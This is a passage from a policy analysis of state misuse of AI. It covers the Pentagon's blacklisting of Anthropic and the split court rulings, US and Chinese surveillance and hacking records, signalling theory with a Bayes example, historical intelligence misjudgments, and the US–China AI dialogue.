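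Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

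Agencies began to comply the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude, and the nuclear regulator turned down a request to use it.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote on 2 March. He called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

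### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures that month. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she blocked them permanently on 27 August. She ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, and she found no sign that Anthropic would. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

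The appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

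The law in the Washington case is broader, because it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). But Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

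By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Lin describes only one such incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also observed that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Such testing reveals a refusal only if someone tries that task.

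The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had worked with Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. Lin saw a "desire to make a public example" of a critic. The contract dispute is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it poorly explains Hegseth's order that contractors end even their civilian business with Anthropic, for which Lin's reading is more convincing.

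### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, and they called "conclusion first and justification later" a hallmark of pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

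The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the D.C. Circuit to grant it, because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Until the court decides, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Civilian agencies may use Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had planned to finish moving its classified work to other models that autumn.

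Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Lin found the company had insisted on.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic was collapsing. In July OpenAI said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like those the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The difference may lie in the exact wording, in who decides whether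 a use is allowed, or in Anthropic's willingness to argue in public. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he runs a competing company, and outsiders would need the full contracts to judge for themselves.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic showed that a large American company can publicly refuse its government and survive. It claims it lost billions of dollars in business, but in November it raised $81.3 billion in what Adevărul describes as the largest share listing in history. A small firm that depended on Pentagon contracts probably couldn't have done the same.

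Americans also learned from the refusal what their government wanted to be free to do. There is no public evidence that the refusal prevented any operation. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and other developers were ready to supply a replacement.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with an AI-enabled coup. On the majority's reading in the Washington ruling, that training can justify excluding a model from defence work, even if the developer means well. A contractual limit avoids this problem, but a developer can't enforce one if it can't see how officials use its model. The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to exclude models trained to refuse, and the full court may yet reverse it.

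Officials punished Anthropic through procurement orders and social media posts, neither of which required an AI model. The government's treatment of the company was therefore not itself state misuse of AI, even if Lin is right that it was illegal.

### Surveillance and immigration enforcement

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The ruling did not settle whether an agency may buy similar data from a broker, and several agencies have done so. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's immigration, border and Secret Service officers had broken privacy rules when they bought and used phone location data. The finding is good evidence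 because the inspector general could read internal files and published the results, but it concerns data purchases, not frontier AI.

Amodei's main worry about domestic surveillance was that an agency can use a language model to search all the data it buys, without a large staff or any change in the law.

The clearest current examples come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. In April 2025 it gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. The public contract doesn't show that a language model chose anyone. In January 2026 Wired reported that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses listed a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarise tips from the public. Police routinely summarise tips, but an inaccurate summary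 could send armed officers to the wrong house.

People facing deportation have less legal protection than criminal defendants. The Fourth Amendment covers immigrants inside the country, but under a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, judges in deportation hearings can usually consider evidence that officers obtained illegally. An unlawful AI search might therefore still lead to someone's deportation.

The most troubling case concerns foreign students. In March 2025 Axios reported, citing unnamed officials, that the State Department would use AI to search social media for students who appeared to support Hamas and then revoke their visas. That September a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. Trial testimony showed that analysts had looked into some 5,000 names, most of them from a website run by anonymous activists. Punishing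 people for peaceful political speech is repression, and the evidence of it here is good, but the claim that AI did the searching depends on the unnamed officials. The repression involving the Xinjiang police app is also well documented, and it did not need a frontier model.

### American offensive hacking

The public evidence about AI in American hacking concerns agencies' permission to use models and their access to them. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive operations. Lin's order also cites news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced it. Michael described Mythos in May as a tool for finding and patching flaws, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so its access doesn't show whether it used the model for patching or for break-ins.

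American law requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. The notices are usually secret, so a few legislators may know much more than the public does. No investigator has published a stage-by-stage account of how the US government used a frontier model in a break-in, comparable to the account of GTG-1002. Such operations may well exist, given the NSA's history and the access it now has, but this is an inference.

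### Chinese allegations of American cyber attacks

Chinese agencies have published better evidence of American hacking than Mao Ning offered in March 2026. In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They listed 41 hacking tools and said 16 were identical to NSA tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. They also said the hackers worked American office hours and took American holidays off.

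Klein blamed China for GTG-1002 on much the same kind of evidence, which should carry the same weight in both cases. The matching tools are better evidence than the office hours, but the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in 2016, and other hackers have reused them since. The NSA's known interest in such targets makes the accusation plausible. Outside specialists could compare the published code with the leaked tools, but they could not examine the university's computers.

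Two later accusations differ in how well they are supported. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA hackers who had attacked the Asian Winter Games, but published little to show how they had identified the three. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and said the agency had used 42 tools. A technical report accompanied this accusation, so specialists could examine at least part of the reasoning. The accusation also comes closest to supporting Mao's claim that Americans have attacked critical infrastructure.

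The technical evidence in these accusations concerns conventional hacking tools and doesn't establish that the NSA used a frontier model. American agencies rarely confirm or deny such charges, so their silence, like Beijing's routine denials, is little evidence either way.

### Comparing the two records

| Use of AI | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| War | Officials and courts confirm that the military used Claude; its tasks are mostly secret | Tenders show that the PLA wants DeepSeek; no public proof of a language model choosing targets |
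| Hacking | Anthropic's terms permitted it; no published operation | Anthropic describes operations in detail; the link to the state rests largely on its word |
| Surveillance and repression | Contracts, an official inventory and court testimony; the part played by language models is unclear | Users' requests to Claude, leaks and published rules; the agency involved is often uncertain |

American institutions expose much of their own government's conduct. Lin's order made private emails between Amodei and Michael public, whereas no Chinese court is likely to publish DeepSeek's correspondence with the PLA. A simple count of known cases therefore makes the United States look worse. Suppose American agencies misused AI ten times and outsiders discovered half of the cases, while Chinese agencies misused it 40 times and outsiders discovered a tenth. The public would know of five American cases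 and four Chinese ones. Nobody knows the real rates of discovery.

American companies and agencies produce most of the reports on Chinese operations, which creates a bias in the other direction. Anthropic watches its ordinary accounts for misuse but can't read what the Pentagon types into Claude Gov. Its reports can therefore include a Chinese police officer who uses a commercial account, but not an American officer who uses Claude Gov for similar work. Anthropic also bans hackers from its commercial service but gave the Pentagon permission for offensive operations. American AI companies sell to the US government, so they have more to gain from exposing its rivals than from exposing it.

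Each record also covers some subjects better than others. American courts and reporters learn the most when the victim lives in the United States and can sue, or when an official is willing to talk. They learn much less when a ministry abroad is hacked. Reports on China mostly miss how agencies there use Chinese models.

A count of known cases therefore can't show which government misuses AI more. It is fairer to compare the same kind of evidence from both countries, such as Pentagon and PLA contracts. The conclusion that China is more repressive at home doesn't depend on a count either, because Beijing publishes its censorship rules and Chinese courts can't overturn them. There is no similar public evidence for comparing the two countries' hacking abroad. The public has a detailed account of GTG-1002 because the hackers used a service that Anthropic was monitoring, but Anthropic would have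 had nothing to report if an NSA team had used Claude Gov.

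## How far a rival's intentions can be known

Officials' past decisions about AI only partly indicate what they will order next, because governments change their minds. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A Chinese analyst who reported in 2024 that Washington wanted closer oversight of frontier AI would have been right, but the report would have been out of date within months.

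A government also rarely has a single intention, so asking what "China" or "the United States" intends may mean asking about several offices that disagree. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" AI. Nine days earlier, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters had revealed that his Commerce Ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai how to curb foreign access to their best models. In Washington, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, yet a month later the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying the company's newest model.

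A rival's intentions are hard to know mainly because a hostile government has good reason to sound peaceful. In September 1938 Hitler assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that he would leave the rest of Czechoslovakia alone if Germany got the Sudetenland. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Germany invaded six months later. A leader with no further ambitions would have given the same assurance, so it was weak evidence of what Hitler intended.

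### Cheap talk and costly signals

Hitler's promise was cheap talk, a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker, so a peaceful leader or an aggressive one could make it. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by faking. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can send such signals. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens afterwards. Or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking.

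Mobilising troops helps to show that a leader is willing to fight, but a leader who wants to show peaceful intentions has to give up something an aggressor would need. Mikhail Gorbachev did this in the last years of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and in December 1988 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men. A Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would have been very unlikely to make such cuts.

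Spending alone does not reveal a country's intentions. A country that spends $10 billion on data centres has shown that it cares about AI, but a peaceful country and an aggressive one would pay the same price for the same chips. A signal helps to tell them apart only if the aggressive country would lose more by sending it.

Neither government can easily bind itself to a promise about AI. Xi faces no voters who could punish him for breaking one, although he might not want to look weak in front of Chinese nationalists. An American president does face voters, but the next president can drop the commitment, as Trump did in 2018 when he left the nuclear agreement that Barack Obama had reached with Iran in 2015. Treaties can help by committing their members and by serving as costly signals (Martin 2010, *International Institutions*). But if a state gives up nothing by joining a treaty and faces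 no penalty for breaking it, joining reveals little about its intentions.

### A worked example of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks that a rival is either hostile (H), meaning that it plans to misuse AI, or restrained (R), meaning that it doesn't. After the analyst sees some evidence, E, the probability that the rival is hostile is:

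P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | R) × P(R)]

P(H) is the probability of hostility the analyst assigns before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the chance that a hostile state would produce this evidence, and P(E | R) is the chance that a restrained state would. If those two chances are equal, the evidence does not change the analyst's estimate.

Every number in the following table is invented for illustration. The analyst initially sees a 40 percent chance that the rival is hostile.

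| What the rival does | Chance if hostile | Chance if restrained | New estimate that it is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that it plans any misuse | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Accepts inspection | 15% | 60% | 14% |
| Refuses inspection | 85% | 40% | 59% |
| Tries to lead the world in AI | 95% | 90% | 41% |

Imagine 100 rivals, of which 40 are hostile and 60 restrained. If all of them are asked to accept inspectors, 6 hostile and 36 restrained rivals agree, so 14 percent of those that agree are hostile. If they are asked for a denial instead, 38 hostile and 57 restrained rivals supply one, so 40 percent of those that deny are hostile, the same share as in the original 100.

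The Chinese and American governments have both issued denials that may be true, but each would have said the same thing if its denial were false. After American intelligence agencies called China the leading military and cyber threat in March 2025, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, said the United States had long "hyped up" the threat as an excuse to keep its military hegemony (StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*). The Pentagon said in February 2026 that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

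A refusal of inspection is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a restrained state may also refuse if it fears that inspectors could copy trade secrets or notice weaknesses in its defences. Acceptance is also less reassuring if the state can hide its work. If a hostile state could keep its secret work in another building, it might accept inspectors half the time instead of 15 percent of the time. Acceptance would then lower the analyst's estimate of the chance that the state is hostile only from 40 to 36 percent.

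Analysts who start with different estimates of a rival's intentions should still revise them in the same direction. With the numbers in the table, an analyst who starts at 80 percent should drop to 50 after the rival accepts inspection, and one who starts at 10 percent should drop to about 3. They will still disagree about the rival's intentions, but less about whether its acceptance of inspection was reassuring.

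### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Officials' beliefs and jobs often affect which evidence they notice when they judge an adversary's intentions. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She expected beliefs and jobs to decide which evidence officials noticed, and this theory fitted the documents best. Of the two other theories she tested, one predicted that officials would rely on actions that involved a sacrifice for the adversary, and the other that they would rely on its military strength.

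Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Chamberlain met Hitler three times around the Sudetenland crisis and told his cabinet that he had gained some influence over him. Colleagues who pointed to Hitler's broken promises did not persuade Chamberlain. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev did much to change his mind about Soviet intentions, in that case for good reason.

Intelligence agencies counted weapons to judge a rival's intentions. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff, who judged the risk of war mainly by German readiness, estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo also found that American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict the size of Soviet forces, then used those predictions as evidence of Soviet intentions.

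Costly signals often failed to convince people who already had a strong opinion. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, British Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden concluded that Germany would not respect its treaties, but Neville Chamberlain still thought Hitler's aims were limited. In the 1980s, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never accepted Gorbachev's concessions as evidence of good intentions because he thought an aggressor would have made them too.

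Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right. She studied only British and American observers, so her findings are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders judge a rival's intentions. They do suggest two mistakes Washington is likely to make. Trump met Xi twice in autumn 2026 and may trust his impression of him too much. US intelligence agencies can count chips and test models, and may be tempted to infer China's plans from the results.

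### China's published plans

China's official plans are better evidence of its priorities than its diplomats' assurances, because the plans' main readers are Chinese officials who have to fund them. According to RAND, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, including health care, farming and robotics. China's leaders also want military benefits, but these goals are mainly economic.

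The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, extends the policy across the economy. These targets are very weak evidence about China's intentions abroad, because a country would want a productive economy whether or not it was preparing to attack its neighbours.

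The plans are much more informative about repression. In 2017 the State Council wrote that AI should track the psychology of groups to keep society stable, which a government would not have written unless it wanted to monitor public opinion. AI Plus also provides for more use of AI to maintain public order. That could mean ordinary policing, such as catching burglars, but the 2017 wording and the police's record make repression the more likely meaning.

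The PLA writes about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders decide faster and directs large numbers of unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was on the horizon, and the party's proposals for the new five-year plan called for faster work on unmanned, intelligent forces and on ways to counter other countries' forces. This doctrine shows how Chinese officers expect to fight, but not whether their leaders will order an unlawful attack. American officers write about automated war in much the same way.

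Xi's statements about human control are fairly weak evidence of his intentions. In November 2024 he and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was sensible, but it required little of either leader, since neither is known to have wanted to give up that control, and it included no way to check compliance.

China's intentions are also harder to judge because key Chinese terms are ambiguous. *Anquan* can mean either safety or security, and "controllable" does not always refer to human control over a machine. In April 2025 Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, by which he meant one that didn't depend on foreign suppliers. An official who promises "safe and controllable" AI may mean AI that avoids accidents, doesn't rely on American chips or doesn't express forbidden opinions.

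China's safety rules are ambiguous in the same way. They require more of companies than a speech does, because companies have to test their models and can lose permission to sell them. But a government might adopt such rules either because it cared about accidents or because it mainly wanted to censor what models tell people. The rules are therefore some evidence that Beijing does not want an AI disaster, but very little evidence about what it would do with AI that works as intended.

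### China's proposed limits on exporting models

The Commerce Ministry's talks with companies in July led to a formal proposal for AI export controls on 16 October 2026. Exporters would need a licence to transfer the core technology of a model trained on "important data" if the model had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The ministry would ban the export of some AI technology for writing malicious code that can attack infrastructure, defence or government systems (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). Technology that a company has already released as open source would be exempt.

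China's export licensing rules were still a draft on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But companies already have to register such exports with the Ministry of Commerce. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that the ministry is collecting data before it decides what to license.

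The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That may be sincere, since FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) also points to growing concern in Beijing about Chinese models' hacking abilities. Other motives would also fit. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed the need to stop core technologies from leaving the country. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the ministry has mostly used the export-control list for technologies where China's dominance gives it leverage over others, such as rare-earth processing. Fear of dissidents is a less likely motive, since an analyst in Tech Policy Press thinks officials are confident, probably rightly, that they already have adequate control of the Chinese internet.

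The limits would hurt China's AI industry. The Jamestown Foundation observes that publishing models lets developers around the world improve them, which partly makes up for China's lack of chips. Chinese companies would also lose foreign customers. But a hostile government might gladly accept these losses to keep its best hacking tools to itself. The ministry's statement mentions "non-state actors or malicious entities" as possible abusers but leaves out Chinese agencies, and the published outline doesn't restrict what the PLA may do with a model.

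The proposal is therefore decent evidence that Beijing worries about how others might use Chinese AI, but poor evidence of Beijing's own plans. The same is true of Washington and Lutnick's June order, which denied foreigners access to Anthropic's new models without limiting how the NSA could use them.

The exemption for open-source releases is more revealing. A government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have a strong reason to stop its companies from publishing their best work, and in late 2026 the Chinese government had not done so. This is only modest evidence against such a plan, because Chinese companies also need open releases to win users and Beijing could change the rule in a few weeks.

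### American strategies and spending

A Chinese analyst reading American documents has the same problem. The White House's AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and Hegseth's strategy memorandum calls for dominance in military AI. But much of the Action Plan is about building data centres, supplying them with electricity, removing regulations and selling American AI to allies. Politicians with no plan to misuse AI would still talk about winning, because voters like to hear it.

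Spending is harder to fake than stated intentions. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year. In 2021 CSET estimated from purchasing records that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. These figures come from different years and count different things, and Chinese records leave out secret programmes, so they do not show that the Pentagon outspends the PLA eight to one.

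RAND compares OpenAI's privately funded Stargate project, a planned investment of $100 billion to $500 billion, with the Chinese state's $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. An official in Beijing may find that alarming. Most of Stargate's computing power will probably go to paying customers, but the official can't tell from the spending alone what else the owners or the US government will use it for.

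The Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. This is somewhat stronger evidence of its intentions than its budget is, because an agency that planned to do either would certainly have refused. But it should raise an analyst's suspicion only a little, because an agency with no such plans could also refuse if it objected, as Hegseth did, to a supplier having a veto.

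If a president accepted those two limits in law, that would be a much better signal than a promise, because a president who wanted to search everyone's data would be giving up a power he needed. A Chinese law that let citizens challenge police searches before an independent court would be at least as strong a signal. Both laws would be better evidence about misuse at home than about hacking abroad.

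### The March 2026 intelligence assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave the official American view of China's aims in its annual threat assessment, published in March. The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and write that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They state this as fact, without a "probably" or a level of confidence.

The US intelligence agencies' 2025 assessment, as quoted by Dawn, held that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 assessment dropped "almost certainly", which means a probability of 95 to 99 percent under the rules for American intelligence analysts. The change makes little difference, since China's State Council published its own 2030 target in 2017. But China did not describe that target as displacing the United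 States, and readers can't tell whether the agencies have secret evidence of that aim or simply drew the obvious conclusion.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the 2026 intelligence assessment represented the intelligence agencies' views, not her own (Gabbard, *Opening Statement As Delivered*, 2026). The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates both cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

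The AI section of the 2026 assessment does not claim that China plans to misuse AI. The 2025 assessment came closer, judging that the PLA "likely" (a 55 to 80 percent probability) planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks. The omission does not prove that the agencies changed their minds, because they may have shortened the text or kept the judgement in a classified version.

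In the 2026 assessment, the agencies also describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks and say it is preparing for possible attacks on them. This is far better evidence of hostile plans than China's wish to lead in AI. The agencies judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed date for unification, but would use force if they thought it necessary.

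Seeking to lead in AI is almost no evidence that a country plans to misuse it, because nearly every country that could lead would like to. In the invented example above, this evidence raised the estimate of hostility only from 40 to 41 percent. In the same section on AI, the American agencies describe American leadership as an advantage worth keeping, and Washington does not treat that as evidence that the United States plans misuse.

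The agencies also report that Beijing has long seen the United States as trying to contain China and undermine the Communist Party's rule. If so, Chinese leaders would want to catch up in AI even without aggressive plans. The agencies add that these leaders will reduce tension when doing so gives them time to strengthen China's position. A conciliatory year would therefore look the same whether the leaders wanted peace or were waiting until China was stronger.

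### The feared German bomb

Past mistakes give some idea of how intelligence agencies misjudge a rival's intentions. They can't show how often the agencies are wrong, because few people remember the estimates that turned out to be right.

The Allies built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. But in early 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and handed the research to civilians. The American project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. By common estimates, the German project cost about a thousandth as much.

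American investigators became satisfied that Germany had no bomb only in November 1944, when they read captured papers in Strasbourg. By then the American bomb project had been gathering momentum for almost three years. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned that the German effort had failed, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945.

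The Allies were probably right about Hitler's intentions, since he would surely have used an atomic bomb, but they were wrong about what he had ordered anyone to build. Similarly, evidence that Chinese or American leaders would like a decisive advantage from AI doesn't show that they have started a project to get one. Still, Allied leaders in 1942 could not know that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and they might have lost the war if they had assumed so and been wrong.

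### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief, and in November 1959 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that a single factory had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Early in 1960 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

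US spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, for reasons that remained after the fear of a Soviet lead had faded.

The analysts had known roughly what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want to produce it. Khrushchev could make his boast whether or not it was true, as Hitler could his promise, but he meant to alarm rather than reassure, because a weak state has reason to sound dangerous. Claims by a Chinese university that its software can plan a battle in seconds, or by an American company that its model is too powerful to release, deserve the same caution, since both may benefit if people are frightened.

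### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The opposite mistake is to believe a promise that nobody can check. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of these weapons. About a year later it began to build Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other medicines while secretly developing biological weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

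In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

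Moscow risked almost nothing by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because the convention had no inspectors. A state could sign whether or not it meant to comply, so the signature should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of Soviet intentions. Misuse of AI would be at least as easy to hide. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, used some of the same buildings for medicines and weapons, and a data centre can switch from legitimate work to misuse without any change visible to a satellite.

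The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile. By ordinary standards, this was strong evidence of its intentions. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The Biological Weapons Convention gave neither government the right to inspect the other.

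## What talks, an incident channel and inspection could show each side

The first agreement between Washington and Beijing on military AI also did not provide for inspections. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the sentence. It is a political statement rather than a treaty, so it did not need legislative approval and courts cannot enforce it.

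The sentence in the Lima statement covers only the final decision and leaves out the systems that tell a leader whether an attack is under way. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system gave a president the same false report and he ordered a strike, his order would still comply with the Lima statement. American nuclear policy in 2022 already went further by promising to keep a person involved in the steps that inform the president's decision and carry it out.

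Neither government can check whether the other complies. Launch procedures are among the most closely guarded state secrets, and a programmer could remove a human step with a software update that satellites could not detect. The statement may be most useful inside each government, where an officer who opposes automating a launch can cite it.

### The September 2026 agreement

American and Chinese officials had already held formal talks on AI once, in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides saw the talks differently, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China treated them as one more way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

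When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI again (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to The Wire China, American media named three AI topics for the summit, which neither government confirmed: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors.

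After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House published the terms in a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" but did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to report.

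Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence", and the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent talked about "SI" in a speech, but Shi and Liu (2026) wrote "artificial intelligence" instead in their November report on it for Xinhua, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

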